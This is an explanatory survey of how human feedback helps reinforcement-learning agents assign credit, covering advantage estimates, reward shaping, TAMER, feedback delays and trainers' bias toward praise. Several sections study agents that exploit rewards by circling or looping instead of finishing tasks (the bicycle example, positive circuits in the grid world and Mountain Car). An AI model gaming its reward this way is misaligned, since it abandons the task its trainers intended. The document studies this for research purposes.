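# Human feedback for credit assignment in reinforcement learning: efficiency and bias

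## Credit, value and what a human signal can say

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying it. In each state, the agent picks an action, moves to a new state and receives a number called the reward. This repeats until the attempt, called an episode, ends. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. The agent isn't shown the right actions, so it has to use the rewards alone to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

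Rewards usually come late. A game program may make forty moves before it wins or loses, and the result alone does not show which moves caused it. The credit assignment problem is to work out how much each action in a sequence contributed to the outcome. Marvin Minsky raised it in 1961, observing that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions", and *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) still uses the line to define its subject. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) notes that psychologists had encountered the same difficulty in the 1940s, calling it the "distal reward problem".

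Credit assignment has become harder as agents take on longer tasks. When a language model learns this way, each action is a token (a word or piece of a word), and one judgment may have to cover thousands of them. Zhang (2026) estimates in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that an answer to a hard competition mathematics problem takes 10,000 to 30,000 tokens or more. Models that browse the web or repair software routinely use more than 100,000 tokens over 10 to 100 turns. If such a model makes a mistake at turn 3, dozens of correct steps after it can receive the same penalty.

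A person watching an agent can often see at once which action mattered. Since the early 2000s, researchers have tried to pass that knowledge to agents by having people rate actions, compare short clips, demonstrate the task or mark the steps of an answer. All of these methods take people's time, and the signals people give are surprisingly easy to misread. Explaining why requires a few exact terms, which can be defined using one very small task.

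### A key and a door

An agent stands beside a key, which it may take or skip. Either way it then walks ten forced steps along a corridor. At the tenth it reaches a door, which pays 10 if the agent has the key and nothing if it hasn't. There is no other reward. (Researchers use a larger relative of this task, Key-to-Door, as a standard test. In the version in *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2021), the agent spends 90 steps gathering apples between the room with the key and the room with the door.)

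Suppose the policy takes the key half the time. The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given step onward. In an episode with the key, the return is 10 from the choice and from every step in the corridor, because the door is still ahead. The *value* of a state, V, is the expected return from that state under the current policy. Before the choice, V is 5, the average of 10 and 0. In the corridor, V is 10 with the key and 0 without it. The value of an action, Q, is the expected return after taking that action and then following the policy. Q is 10 for taking the key and 0 for skipping it. The *advantage* is Q minus V, which is +5 for taking the key and −5 for skipping it. In the corridor, Q equals V, so every step has an advantage of 0.

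The advantages fit common sense, since only the choice at the key affected the outcome. Plain return credits all eleven actions with 10, yet much learning uses it. Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of each action the agent took in proportion to its credit, and the simplest of them, REINFORCE, can use the return as the credit. In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) describe this logic as *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, because whatever came before the reward gets credit for it.

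Using the return as credit gives the same average update as using the advantage. Suppose a single number sets the log-odds of taking the key, and after each episode the learner shifts that number by the credit times the slope of the log-probability of its action. At even odds, the slope is +1/2 for taking the key and −1/2 for skipping it. With the return as credit, the shift is 10 × 1/2 = 5 for an episode with the key and 0 × −1/2 = 0 for one without it, which averages 2.5. With the advantage as credit, the shifts are 5 × 1/2 and −5 × −1/2, which are both 2.5. Subtracting V doesn't change the average because V is the same whichever action the agent picks.

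Return credits are noisier than advantage credits, especially in the corridor. If the agent can also choose which side to walk on, and the choice has no consequences, return credits push the policy by 5 towards the chosen side at every step of every successful episode. These pushes cancel only over many episodes. Advantage credits don't push the policy towards either side. Schulman and colleagues note that the advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible among the credits a policy gradient could use.

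Rewards that arrive between an action and its outcome also add noise. In *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) placed a long period of apple-gathering between an early action and its late reward. They showed that when the apple rewards vary a lot, the learning signal for the early action weakens in inverse proportion to their variance. In one test, the agent had to find a coloured square early on and use its colour at the end. Agents learned to find the square when apples were worth nothing, learned more slowly when each apple was worth a point, and failed as the apple rewards became more variable.

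To use the advantage, the agent has to estimate V from experience. A common estimate of an action's advantage is the reward plus V of the next state minus V of the current one. With the correct values, this gives +5 at the key, 0 along the corridor and 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 at the door. An agent whose V is 0 everywhere gets 0 at the key and 10 at the door, so all the credit goes to the last step. Even if it fully corrects each V on every visit, the value moves back only one state per successful episode, and the key first gets credit in the eleventh.

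Many methods also discount rewards, multiplying them by a factor gamma for each step of delay. Gamma has been 1 so far. At 0.9, the door's reward of 10 is worth about 3.5 at the moment of choice, and the two advantages shrink to about ±1.7. Hung and colleagues calculate that even at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away loses nearly two thirds of its weight. Discounting reduces noise because distant rewards count for less, but it can also change which action is best. If the agent immediately received a coin worth 4 for skipping the key, taking the key would still be better without discounting, by 10 to 4. At gamma 0.9, skipping the key would be better, by 4 to about 3.5, and more training would not correct that preference.

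It is still unclear whether any of these numbers should be called credit. Pignatelli and colleagues argue that the field has never agreed on a definition, and that Q is popular partly because it captures a correlation between actions and outcomes, which is much easier to learn from experience than a more robust causal measure. Luck also makes credit hard to assign. Mesnard and colleagues give the example of Alice, who plays a football game badly but wins because Megan, a team-mate she has never met, turns out to be very good. The return minus V credits Alice's mistakes for the win because V could not account for Megan's skill in advance, whereas anyone watching would know that the mistakes did not help.

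### What "good" could mean

Suppose that watcher now stands beside the corridor and says "good" after some of the agent's steps. (This ignores, for now, that people react late, so a word meant for the key may arrive when the agent is already walking.) The watcher knows what the key is for. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) notes that a teacher's evaluation therefore already takes account of an action's long-term consequences, unlike an ordinary reward. But a number given by a person can have at least four different meanings, and in the key task these meanings lead to different numbers.

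| What the trainer reports | Taking the key | Walking, with the key | Opening the door | Skipping the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Q | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Advantage | +5 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Correctness | right | no choice to judge | no choice to judge | wrong |

If "good" is a reward, the learner must add it up over time and still has to solve the whole credit assignment problem. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2011 study by Pilarski and colleagues that took this approach. They used a human trainer's feedback of +0.5 or −0.5 as the reward for a standard learning algorithm, which found useful policies when the trainer was consistent and worse ones when the trainer wasn't.

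If the trainer uses "good" to rate an action's Q-value, the rating already accounts for delayed rewards. The learner only has to predict the trainer's rating for each action and take the action with the highest prediction, as in TAMER, a system from 2009. If the trainer is rating the advantage instead, the learner can use the rating directly in the policy-gradient update in place of its own advantage estimate, as in COACH, a later method.

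Mere correctness calls for counting. Advise, a method from 2013, assumes that the trainer labels an action correctly with probability C. It then sets the probability that the action is a good one at

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ),

where Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. With C at 0.8 and two more rights than wrongs for taking the key, this comes to 0.64 / 0.68, or about 94%. The agent multiplies that figure by its own probability of taking the action and rescales. Even the surveys disagree about what sort of signal this is. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) presents Advise as reading feedback as direct labels on the policy, while Zhang and colleagues file it under feedback as reward.

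How the learner interprets feedback matters more as the agent improves. Once the agent takes the key nine times in ten, V before the choice is 9 and the advantage of taking the key has dropped from +5 to +1, while Q is still 10. A trainer who reports advantage will therefore praise the agent less and less for the same correct action, and a learner that treats this praise as Q will lower its estimate of the value of taking the key. Comparisons between clips are ambiguous in a similar way, because a person may prefer the clip with more reward or the one with less regret, meaning the behaviour falls less far short of the best possible.

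### Adding rewards without changing the task

Many tasks already have a reward, but it comes late, so the obvious use of a trainer's "good" is as a bonus along the way. This is reward shaping, and it has a well-known flaw. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for heading towards the goal but did not penalise it for heading away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Klassen's (2016) slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show the problem with simple arithmetic. If every move carries a penalty of 1 and a forward move earns a bonus of 3, then one step forward and one step back nets +1, and the agent can repeat that for ever.

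The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Give every state a number Φ, its potential, and for each move add the reward

F = gamma × Φ(next state) − Φ(state).

They proved that this addition does not change which policies are optimal. This holds for any function Φ of the state, even a badly chosen one.

When gamma is 1, an agent that goes around a loop from A to B to C and back to A collects Φ(B) − Φ(A), then Φ(C) − Φ(B), then Φ(A) − Φ(C), which add up to 0. The bicycle would gain 3 going forward and lose 3 coming back. Over a whole episode, the potentials in the middle also cancel, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(start). If Φ(end) is set to 0, every policy's return from a given start shifts by the same amount, −Φ(start), so the order of the policies doesn't change and the same policy remains the best.

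If V is used as the potential Φ in the key task, Φ is 5 before the choice, 10 with the key, and 0 without the key or after the episode ends. Taking the key then gives an immediate shaped reward of 10 − 5 = +5, and skipping it gives 0 − 5 = −5. The corridor gives 0, and the door gives 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. The totals are +5 and −5 instead of 10 and 0, both lower by 5. Each step's shaped reward equals its advantage, an identity on which Schulman and colleagues build their estimator. A trainer who can say roughly how promising each situation looks could therefore supply a Φ. If that judgement is poor, the agent may learn slowly, but its goal does not change.

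The guarantee requires that the potential at the end of an episode not depend on what the agent did, a condition Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. If holding the key kept its potential of 10 after the door, an agent that could earn 15 by skipping the key would take it anyway. With gamma below 1, single steps around a loop can earn extra reward, although no policy raises its total return by looping. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Without more knowledge of the task, any other form of added reward may make a bad policy look best, unless it only rescales the whole reward. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for several common learners, adding F from potential-based advice is equivalent to starting the Q estimates at Φ.

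For human feedback, the theorem's largest limit is that it covers only rewards *added* to a task reward that stays in place. When a language model trains against a reward model, a network that predicts human judgements, those predictions replace the task reward. No separate task reward remains for the theorem to apply to, and Bahrpeyma classes such methods as outside its scope.

### Three kinds of bias, four kinds of cost

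People who write about this subject use "bias" for three different faults, and the cures differ.

An estimator is biased when it is wrong on average. The agent that prefers the coin because gamma is 0.9 has a biased estimator, and so may an agent that relies on a V it has not yet learned properly. Schulman and colleagues consider such bias worse than noise because more data reduces noise, whereas a biased learner can settle on a poor policy however much data it gets. Correcting the bias requires a better formula.

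A rater is biased when their mistakes tend to go in the same direction. For example, a trainer who likes brisk walking will say "good" to an agent that walks off quickly without the key. The parameter C in Advise accounts for random mistakes, which average out with more labels. More labels don't remove a bias that raters share, so correcting it requires better instructions, different raters or a model of the bias.

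The remaining fault, misreading a signal as a quantity it is not, can occur even when the rater makes no mistake. Suppose a trainer accurately reports Q as 10 after each of the eleven steps, and the learner treats the numbers as rewards. An episode with the key now looks worth 110. If the corridor has an optional detour of three extra steps, the agent will take it for another 30. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) cites surveys that criticise overly simple models of the human and misspecification, and this example shows both. Simulated trainers help to isolate the fault, because the experimenter knows exactly which quantity they report. Zhang and colleagues report that, in such tests, a method's convergence depended critically on whether the feedback matched the interpretation built into it.

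Feedback also has to justify the human time, labels, environment steps (the actions an agent must take in order to learn) and computation it requires. Needing fewer labels does not always save human time. Zhang and colleagues report that comparisons between clips can work with feedback on as little as 1% of an agent's actions, but warn that watching two clips and choosing between them may take more time and effort than making a single judgement. Environment steps are easier to collect in a simulator than on a robot; the simulated two-legged walkers of Schulman and colleagues needed experience equal to one or two weeks of real time. Training reward models and value estimates takes computation.

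One resource can often substitute for another. Hung and colleagues note that larger batches of experience average out the noise in credit but require more environment steps. In the key task, the one-step learner needs ten successful episodes before the key can earn any credit. With even odds of success, that takes about twenty episodes, or 220 environment steps, whereas a trainer can credit the key by saying "good" once at the right moment.

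## Sharing a button press among recent actions (TAMER, 2009)

Because people react late, a trainer's "good" may arrive after a fast agent has moved on to other actions. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presents TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a learning method that allows for this delay. A trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learns only from these presses and ignores any reward the task provides.

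Knox and Stone argue that the credit assignment problem of ordinary reinforcement learning is "no longer present with an attentive human trainer". Like the watcher in the key task, the trainer can foresee where an action leads and judge it within a second or so. The learner still has the much smaller problem of working out which of the last few actions the trainer was judging.

### Predicting the trainer's signal

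A TAMER agent learns a regression model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts the signal the trainer would give for action a in state s. In the 2009 experiments, the model was a weighted sum of numerical features of the state and action. At each time step, the agent checks whether the trainer has pressed a key. If so, it subtracts the model's prediction from the actual signal and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It then takes the available action with the highest predicted signal.

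If the trainer is silent, the model does not change. Knox and Stone reasoned that a silent trainer may be distracted, or may have left because they were satisfied with the agent's behavior. An agent that treated silence as a rating of 0 would slowly unlearn good behavior after the trainer left.

Most reinforcement learning agents need some random actions to discover better ones, but here the trainer's feedback can lead the agent to try other actions. Suppose the model predicts feedback of 0.5 for going left and 0.3 for going right. A few presses of disapproval push the prediction for left below 0.3, and the agent tries going right. This fails when the trainer does not know that a better action exists.

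The agent also does not add up future signals, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. That is reasonable if the trainer already takes the future into account when pressing the button. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) acknowledge in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* that this means more work for the trainer. The trainer has to teach the correct action in each situation, such as turning left at a certain corner, and cannot just mark the goal and let the agent find the way. Knox and Stone (2014) later built VI-TAMER, a version that does look ahead.

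### Dividing one press

Knox and Stone tested the method on two tasks that run at different speeds. In Tetris, an action is the final placement of a falling piece. The agent made less than one placement per second, so trainers could respond to each one separately. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to reach the top. The agent took a new action about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to label actions one by one.

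For the fast task, Knox and Stone assume that each press is aimed at a single action and that the trainer's delay follows a known probability density f. An action's credit is the probability that it was the target. If the action's time slot began b seconds before the press and ended e seconds before it, then

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = e to x = b.

For Mountain Car they took every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds to be equally likely, on the grounds that people cannot respond in under 0.2 seconds. The density is therefore 1/0.4 = 2.5 per second inside that window and 0 outside it. If the press comes just as a step ends, the four latest steps receive these credits:

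| Time before the press | Overlap with the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 150 ms | none | 0 |
| 150 to 300 ms | 100 ms | 0.25 |
| 300 to 450 ms | 150 ms | 0.375 |
| 450 to 600 ms | 150 ms | 0.375 |

The learner multiplies each step's features by that step's credit, adds the results, and compares the model's prediction for this sum with the value of the press. Suppose approval counts as 1, the model initially predicts 0 for everything, and each step has one feature that no other step shares. With a learning rate of 0.1, the predictions for the four steps rise by 0, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.0375.

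Most of the credit from any one press therefore goes to actions the trainer did not mean. Over many presses these errors tend to average out, because the approved action keeps appearing in the window while its neighbours vary. If two actions always occur together, though, no number of presses can show which one the trainer meant.

### Tetris and Mountain Car

The trainers knew nothing about the agent's features or its learning algorithm, and in each task at least a quarter of them could not program. Nine people trained Tetris agents, and Knox and Stone reported each person's third run, after two practice runs. By the third game of that run, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. When Knox and Stone trained an agent with Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learns Q from the task's reward, it cleared only about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games.

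Policy search methods, which try out whole policies over many games and keep the ones that score well, eventually did far better than TAMER. The best one learned nothing in its first 500 games but cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000. That was nearly 9,000 times as many lines as TAMER cleared, using 1,000 times as many games. Another method learned nothing in its first 100 games and cleared 348,895 lines per game after 5,000. Most TAMER trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further.

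Nineteen people each trained Mountain Car agents for three runs of twenty episodes, with the first run as practice. Knox and Stone compared these agents with two Sarsa(λ) agents, one tuned to collect as much reward as possible over 3 episodes and the other over 20. On average, the TAMER agents beat the 3-episode version throughout. They beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes, after which the two were about level. Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

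The episode counts in these comparisons omit the trainers' practice runs for TAMER and the fifty or more rounds of tuning for Sarsa. The gap in early Tetris is still too large for practice to explain easily, but the head start in Mountain Car is modest.

### Combining the trainer with the task's reward

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011) describe human feedback as rich but flawed, while a task's own reward gives little information at each step but is correct by definition. They therefore tried to keep TAMER's fast early learning without its lower peak performance. Two of them acted as trainers, giving ten episodes of feedback to Sarsa(λ) agents that learned for 500 episodes in total. The feedback began at the start, after 20 episodes or after 60.

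One method added the predicted human signal to the task's reward. It helped while the trainer was present, but performance collapsed within 50 episodes of the trainer leaving and took about 100 episodes to recover. The other method did not change the reward and added the prediction to Q only when the agent chose an action. This method did better than using Sarsa(λ) alone at all three starting points, both over the whole run and in the last 100 episodes.

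The likely reason is that a learner can misread a trainer's long-term judgements as rewards and add them up, as described earlier. Using the prediction only to choose actions avoids this double counting.

### Learning from images

The linear model needed hand-designed features. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced it with a neural network that learns from the screen, and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. Each state was a pair of screen images containing 51,200 pixel values, far too many to learn about from a few minutes of feedback. So before any human training, they used screens from random play to train part of the network to compress the images into 100 numbers. The trainer's button presses then had to train only a small network that took those numbers as input.

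They also had the agent store every press for reuse and learn from a sample of the stored presses every 10 time steps. Trainers gave about one signal per 25 steps. The original TAMER compares a press with the weighted sum of the predictions for recent actions, so if two equally credited actions have predictions of 0 and 2, a press of 1 produces no correction. Deep TAMER instead compares the press with each prediction separately and moves both towards 1. Warnell and colleagues thought this was closer to what trainers mean, since people judge individual actions.

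Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, giving roughly 1,000 signals. On average, the agents outscored their trainers after 7 minutes and an expert player after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up bowling better than their trainers. The original linear TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images, and standard deep reinforcement learning methods fail at this game even after 50 to 100 million steps. Warnell and colleagues tested only Bowling, which suits the method because only a few decisions per ball matter and anyone can see how many pins fall.

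### When the assumed delay is wrong

If a Mountain Car trainer takes a full second to respond, the 0.2-to-0.6-second window contains only later actions, and the action they meant gets no credit. Slow responses led to a similar problem in Bowling. Warnell and colleagues assumed that delays were spread evenly up to 4 seconds, but they also had eight people train agents with a delay density suggested in the 2009 paper, which peaks at about 0.3 seconds. Those agents learned less well. The trainers tended to wait for the pins to fall, so they pressed the button 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The even spread gives that interval more than half of the credit, compared with only about 1% under the 2009 density.

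This counts against TAMER's founding claim, because these trainers waited to see the result of a throw instead of foreseeing it. The method still worked because the result came within seconds. If the pins had taken two minutes to fall, a window wide enough to include the throw would have covered about 2,400 frames. Knox and Stone had already named tasks with delayed results as a problem for future work.

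A rough guess at the delay can be good enough if it covers the right actions. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) simulated trainers whose feedback on a maze came 0, 1 or 2 steps late, with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The delay eliminated the benefit of feedback for an agent that added each signal to its reward as if it were immediate. Their agent combined Deep TAMER's predictions with a Q learned from the task's reward. It learned faster than the alternatives, even though it wrongly assumed that the three delays were equally likely. When the feedback stopped after 30 episodes, the combined agent kept improving, while Deep TAMER alone stalled.

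The right delay also varies between people and tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) reports that just over 1 second worked for its trainers, while an earlier study had used 0.2 seconds. Robots add further delay. When Knox and colleagues trained the wheeled robot Nexi in 2013, it paused after each new command before visibly moving, so rewards could go to the wrong action. They made each action last 1.5 or 2.5 seconds so that the trainer had time to see what the robot was doing.

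### Continuous ratings, late takeovers and brain signals

In the more recent *GUIDE* (2024), the trainer gives a continuous rating at every decision instead of an occasional key press, and the agent adds this rating to the task's sparse reward. A second network learns to predict the ratings and eventually replaces the trainer. Because a trainer's standards drift during a session, *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) turns the ratings into comparisons between moments within a short time window, which avoids comparing early scores with much later ones.

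Delay also hurts learning when people give much richer signals than a button press. In some robot training, a person takes the controls when the robot errs, and the robot learns to imitate the correction. If the person takes over late, the correction shows the robot how to escape a crash but not how to avoid the drift that led to it. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) measured the effect of delay on a simulated humanoid with an artificial expert. With the same amount of data, the learner's reward was 4,165 when the expert stepped in promptly, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones.

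They then had people supervise simulated cars and rate, on a four-point scale, how late each takeover had come. Blaming all 30 steps before a takeover equally worked badly, because some of those steps were fine. Their method learns a cost for each action by comparing whole stretches of driving that did and did not lead to a takeover, taking the lateness ratings into account. On a simulated motorway, its cars crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for plain imitation. This result took more than 2,200 takeovers, and cruder lateness ratings raised the rate of crashing or leaving the road to 58%.

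Brain signals could replace the key press. When a person notices an error, electrodes on the scalp can detect a response called an error-related potential. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, put its negative peak at 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and its positive peak at 200 to 500. The response is involuntary and its timing is fairly predictable, which makes it easier to divide credit among recent actions. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) used it to shape the reward for a seven-jointed robot arm reaching around obstacles. The arm learned faster than with the sparse task reward alone, though its success rate depended on how much weight the brain signal received. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) points out that earlier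 systems usually reduced the response to a yes or no, and that many needed calibrating for each user.

Scanners that measure blood flow in the brain are less affected by movement but much slower. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people as they watched or controlled agents in three tasks. Their classifiers distinguished good behaviour from bad with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) of 67%, compared with 50% by chance. Scores fell to around chance on people whose data was not used in training. The signals also lag by 5 to 7 seconds, during which a Mountain Car agent would take another 33 to 46 actions. Santaniello and colleagues have not yet used these signals to train an agent.

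## Trainers who praise too much (a simulated kitchen and a grid world)

A trainer's feedback can mislead a learner even when it is well timed, because people use praise for more than judging the last action. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) examined how untrained people use a reward signal. Earlier systems had mostly fed human rewards to a standard algorithm as if they came from the task.

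The simulated kitchen is a video game in which a robot, Sophie, learns to bake a cake. The robot has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven possible actions in each. Disasters such as putting the eggs in the oven end the attempt with a reward of −1. The robot uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q from rewards, with a discount factor of 0.75.

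Eighteen people trained the robot. At any moment they could use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1, and they could click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The algorithm treated all rewards alike, so the clicks only showed what people had in mind. The instructions described the rewards as feedback and said that participants could not tell the robot what to do. Participants earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake the robot could bake alone after training. All but one taught it the task.

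Many of the trainers used rewards to tell the robot what to do next. For eight people, fewer than half of the messages about objects concerned the object the robot had last used. The clearest sign was that 15 of the 18 people praised the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf, which could only mean "use this".

Q-learning can only credit actions the robot has already taken. If the robot has just made a wrong move and the trainer praises the bowl to draw its attention, the wrong move gets the credit. A time window like TAMER's doesn't help, because the action the trainer has in mind has not happened yet. Many participants eventually noticed that the object messages made no difference and stopped sending them.

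Their rewards also leaned positive, with 69.8% above zero on average. The robot's progress does not explain this, since most people already gave mostly positive rewards in the first quarter of training, when it was still doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage the robot, and several said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Alternatively, people may have given up on punishment because the robot showed no immediate reaction to it. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) cites a later study that gives the first explanation some support. In that study, people were less likely to put encouragement into their ratings when they had a separate button for it.

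In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), Knox and Stone found the same bias toward praise in the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or Mountain Car. Forty-five gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines per game, yet their trainers gave them more praise than punishment.

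The robot's looks may also affect how much people praise it. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) had 14 people judge recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy. Half the recordings showed clear failures. The average ratio of positive to negative signals was 2.65 when the robot had a cute face with large eyes and 1.71 when it had a plainer one. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.061).

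People don't always give more praise than criticism, however. In *FRESH*, Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) collected labels on recorded Atari games and got about five "bad" labels for every "good" one. Much of the early material was random play, and people may feel less need to be encouraging when they grade a recording.

### Why praise can stop an agent from finishing

Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each step towards a goal and −0.5 for each step away. An agent one step from the goal can finish, which earns 1 and ends the episode. Or it can step away and back for ever, earning −0.5, +1, −0.5, +1 and so on. Each round trip is worth gamma − 0.5 at its start, and the next one begins two steps later, so the whole sequence is worth

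(gamma − 0.5) / (1 − gamma²).

| Discount factor (gamma) | Finishing | Stepping away and back for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 1 | no limit |

The loop becomes the better choice once gamma exceeds about 0.82. Knox and Stone call such a loop a *positive circuit*. The bicycle that circled its starting point had the same problem, but programmers wrote its reward, while here the reward comes from a trainer who judges each step fairly as it is taken.

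The trainer could fix this example with a final reward of about 25 at gamma 0.99, but no finite reward would be enough at gamma 1. They could also punish each step away by at least 0.97, almost as much as they reward a step forward. In a real task, though, they would have to track the totals around every possible loop.

TAMER avoids the problem by using a discount factor of 0. Sophie's 0.75 would also have been low enough in this example. Knox and Stone observed that almost every earlier system trained by human reward had discounted heavily, often with a factor between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning rarely uses one below 0.9. Nobody had pointed out this pattern before, and positive circuits are a good reason for it.

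### Thirty squares and a robot looking for water

To test this, Knox and Stone needed an agent that would reliably exploit whatever rewards its trainer gave. Their VI-TAMER agent learns to predict the trainer's signal, as TAMER does, but then treats the predictions as rewards and plans ahead. It repeatedly updates the value of every state s using

V(s) = the largest value, over all actions, of [predicted reward + gamma × V(next state)].

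The grid had only 30 squares, so the program could update all of it about 40 times between moves. The agent therefore followed a nearly optimal policy for the trainer's current rewards. If it still failed the task, the cause was what it was maximising, not slow learning.

People recruited online taught a simulated robot to reach water as fast as possible. The shortest route took 19 moves. Each person trained a robot that used one of the five discount factors in the table, until it had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained.

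Success fell steadily as gamma rose. Significantly fewer agents reached the water all five times at gamma 0.9 and gamma 1 than at gamma 0, although the drop at 0.7 could have been due to chance. Knox and Stone then searched the 42 reward models for positive circuits and found at least one in 35 of them, or 83%. (Their article also gives 86.6%, which does not match this count.) Even among trainers who punished more than they praised, half had created a positive circuit.

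At each discount factor (gamma), no agent reached the water when the ratio of praise to punishment was above a certain threshold, and this threshold fell as gamma rose. Some trainers seem to have adapted, since most gave more punishment than praise at gamma 0.99 and 1. One trainer at 0.9 reported that only the punishment key had any effect.

Knox and Stone also reused reward models from 19 of the earlier Mountain Car trainers. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance at a gamma of 1, and 18 did at 0.99. Yet every model gave the agent more predicted reward per episode at gamma 1 than at gamma 0, so the agents collected more praise even as they did worse at the task. These trainers had originally taught agents with a gamma of 0, so they had no chance to respond to the looping. The grid-world trainers did, so their results are stronger evidence.

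One remedy is to make every reward negative so that the agent learns to end the episode quickly, but this also encourages bad endings, such as falling into a pit. Knox and Stone instead made the task continuous: when the agent reached the water, it returned to the start and kept collecting rewards. If the trainer praises every step of the route, repeating it forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 at gamma 0.99, compared with 24.6 for the loop.

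Knox and Stone repeated the experiment with 107 trainers. Success no longer fell as gamma rose, except at gamma 1, which is unsuitable for a task that never ends. Planning ahead also brought a benefit that TAMER lacks. Of the 19 successful agents trained at gamma 0.99, 18 could find the water from all ten squares off the usual route. When that route was blocked near the water, 9 of the 19 found another way. Only 1 of 14 did so at gamma 0.9, and none did at lower gammas. Many of the far-sighted agents had apparently learned where the goal was, not just which way to turn on each square.

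This remedy requires updating every state, which is impossible in a large task. Knox and Stone therefore tried a version that limited its computation to states within 40 moves of the agent, favouring the most promising ones. In the continuing task, the median time to first reach the water rose from 70 steps to 250. They suspect that praise was again responsible. Every state began with a value of 0, so praise made familiar squares look better than unexplored ones, and the agent stayed near the familiar squares. The trainer then could not praise the squares near the water. Knox and Stone still recommend a low discount factor for practical systems.

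### Praise as a message

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues argued that people use feedback to tell a learner which actions are correct, and expect it to work out what they mean. On this view, people do not design rewards for an agent that will try to collect as many as possible, so too much praise may not be the root of the problem.

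Participants had to train virtual dogs to follow a garden path into a house without stepping on the flowerbeds. The garden was a grid of nine squares. In the first experiment, each participant saw 24 moves, each by a different dog, and responded to each move on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Participants also said whether a dog would prefer various mixtures of punishment and reward to nothing.

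Of 39 people, 36 gave feedback that created at least one loop a dog would enjoy, even judging by what they themselves said dogs like. Their average rating was −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the loops did not depend on praise outweighing punishment overall. Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 seemed to judge the square the dog had stepped onto, so they praised the dog for walking along the path even when it went in the wrong direction.

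Ho and colleagues also tested whether people phase out these rewards as a dog improves, using a dog whose progress was scripted. After the dog had performed perfectly for seven days of game time, people still gave rewards for the intermediate steps, but smaller ones. The one loop tested at that point no longer reliably produced a net positive reward, although other loops might have.

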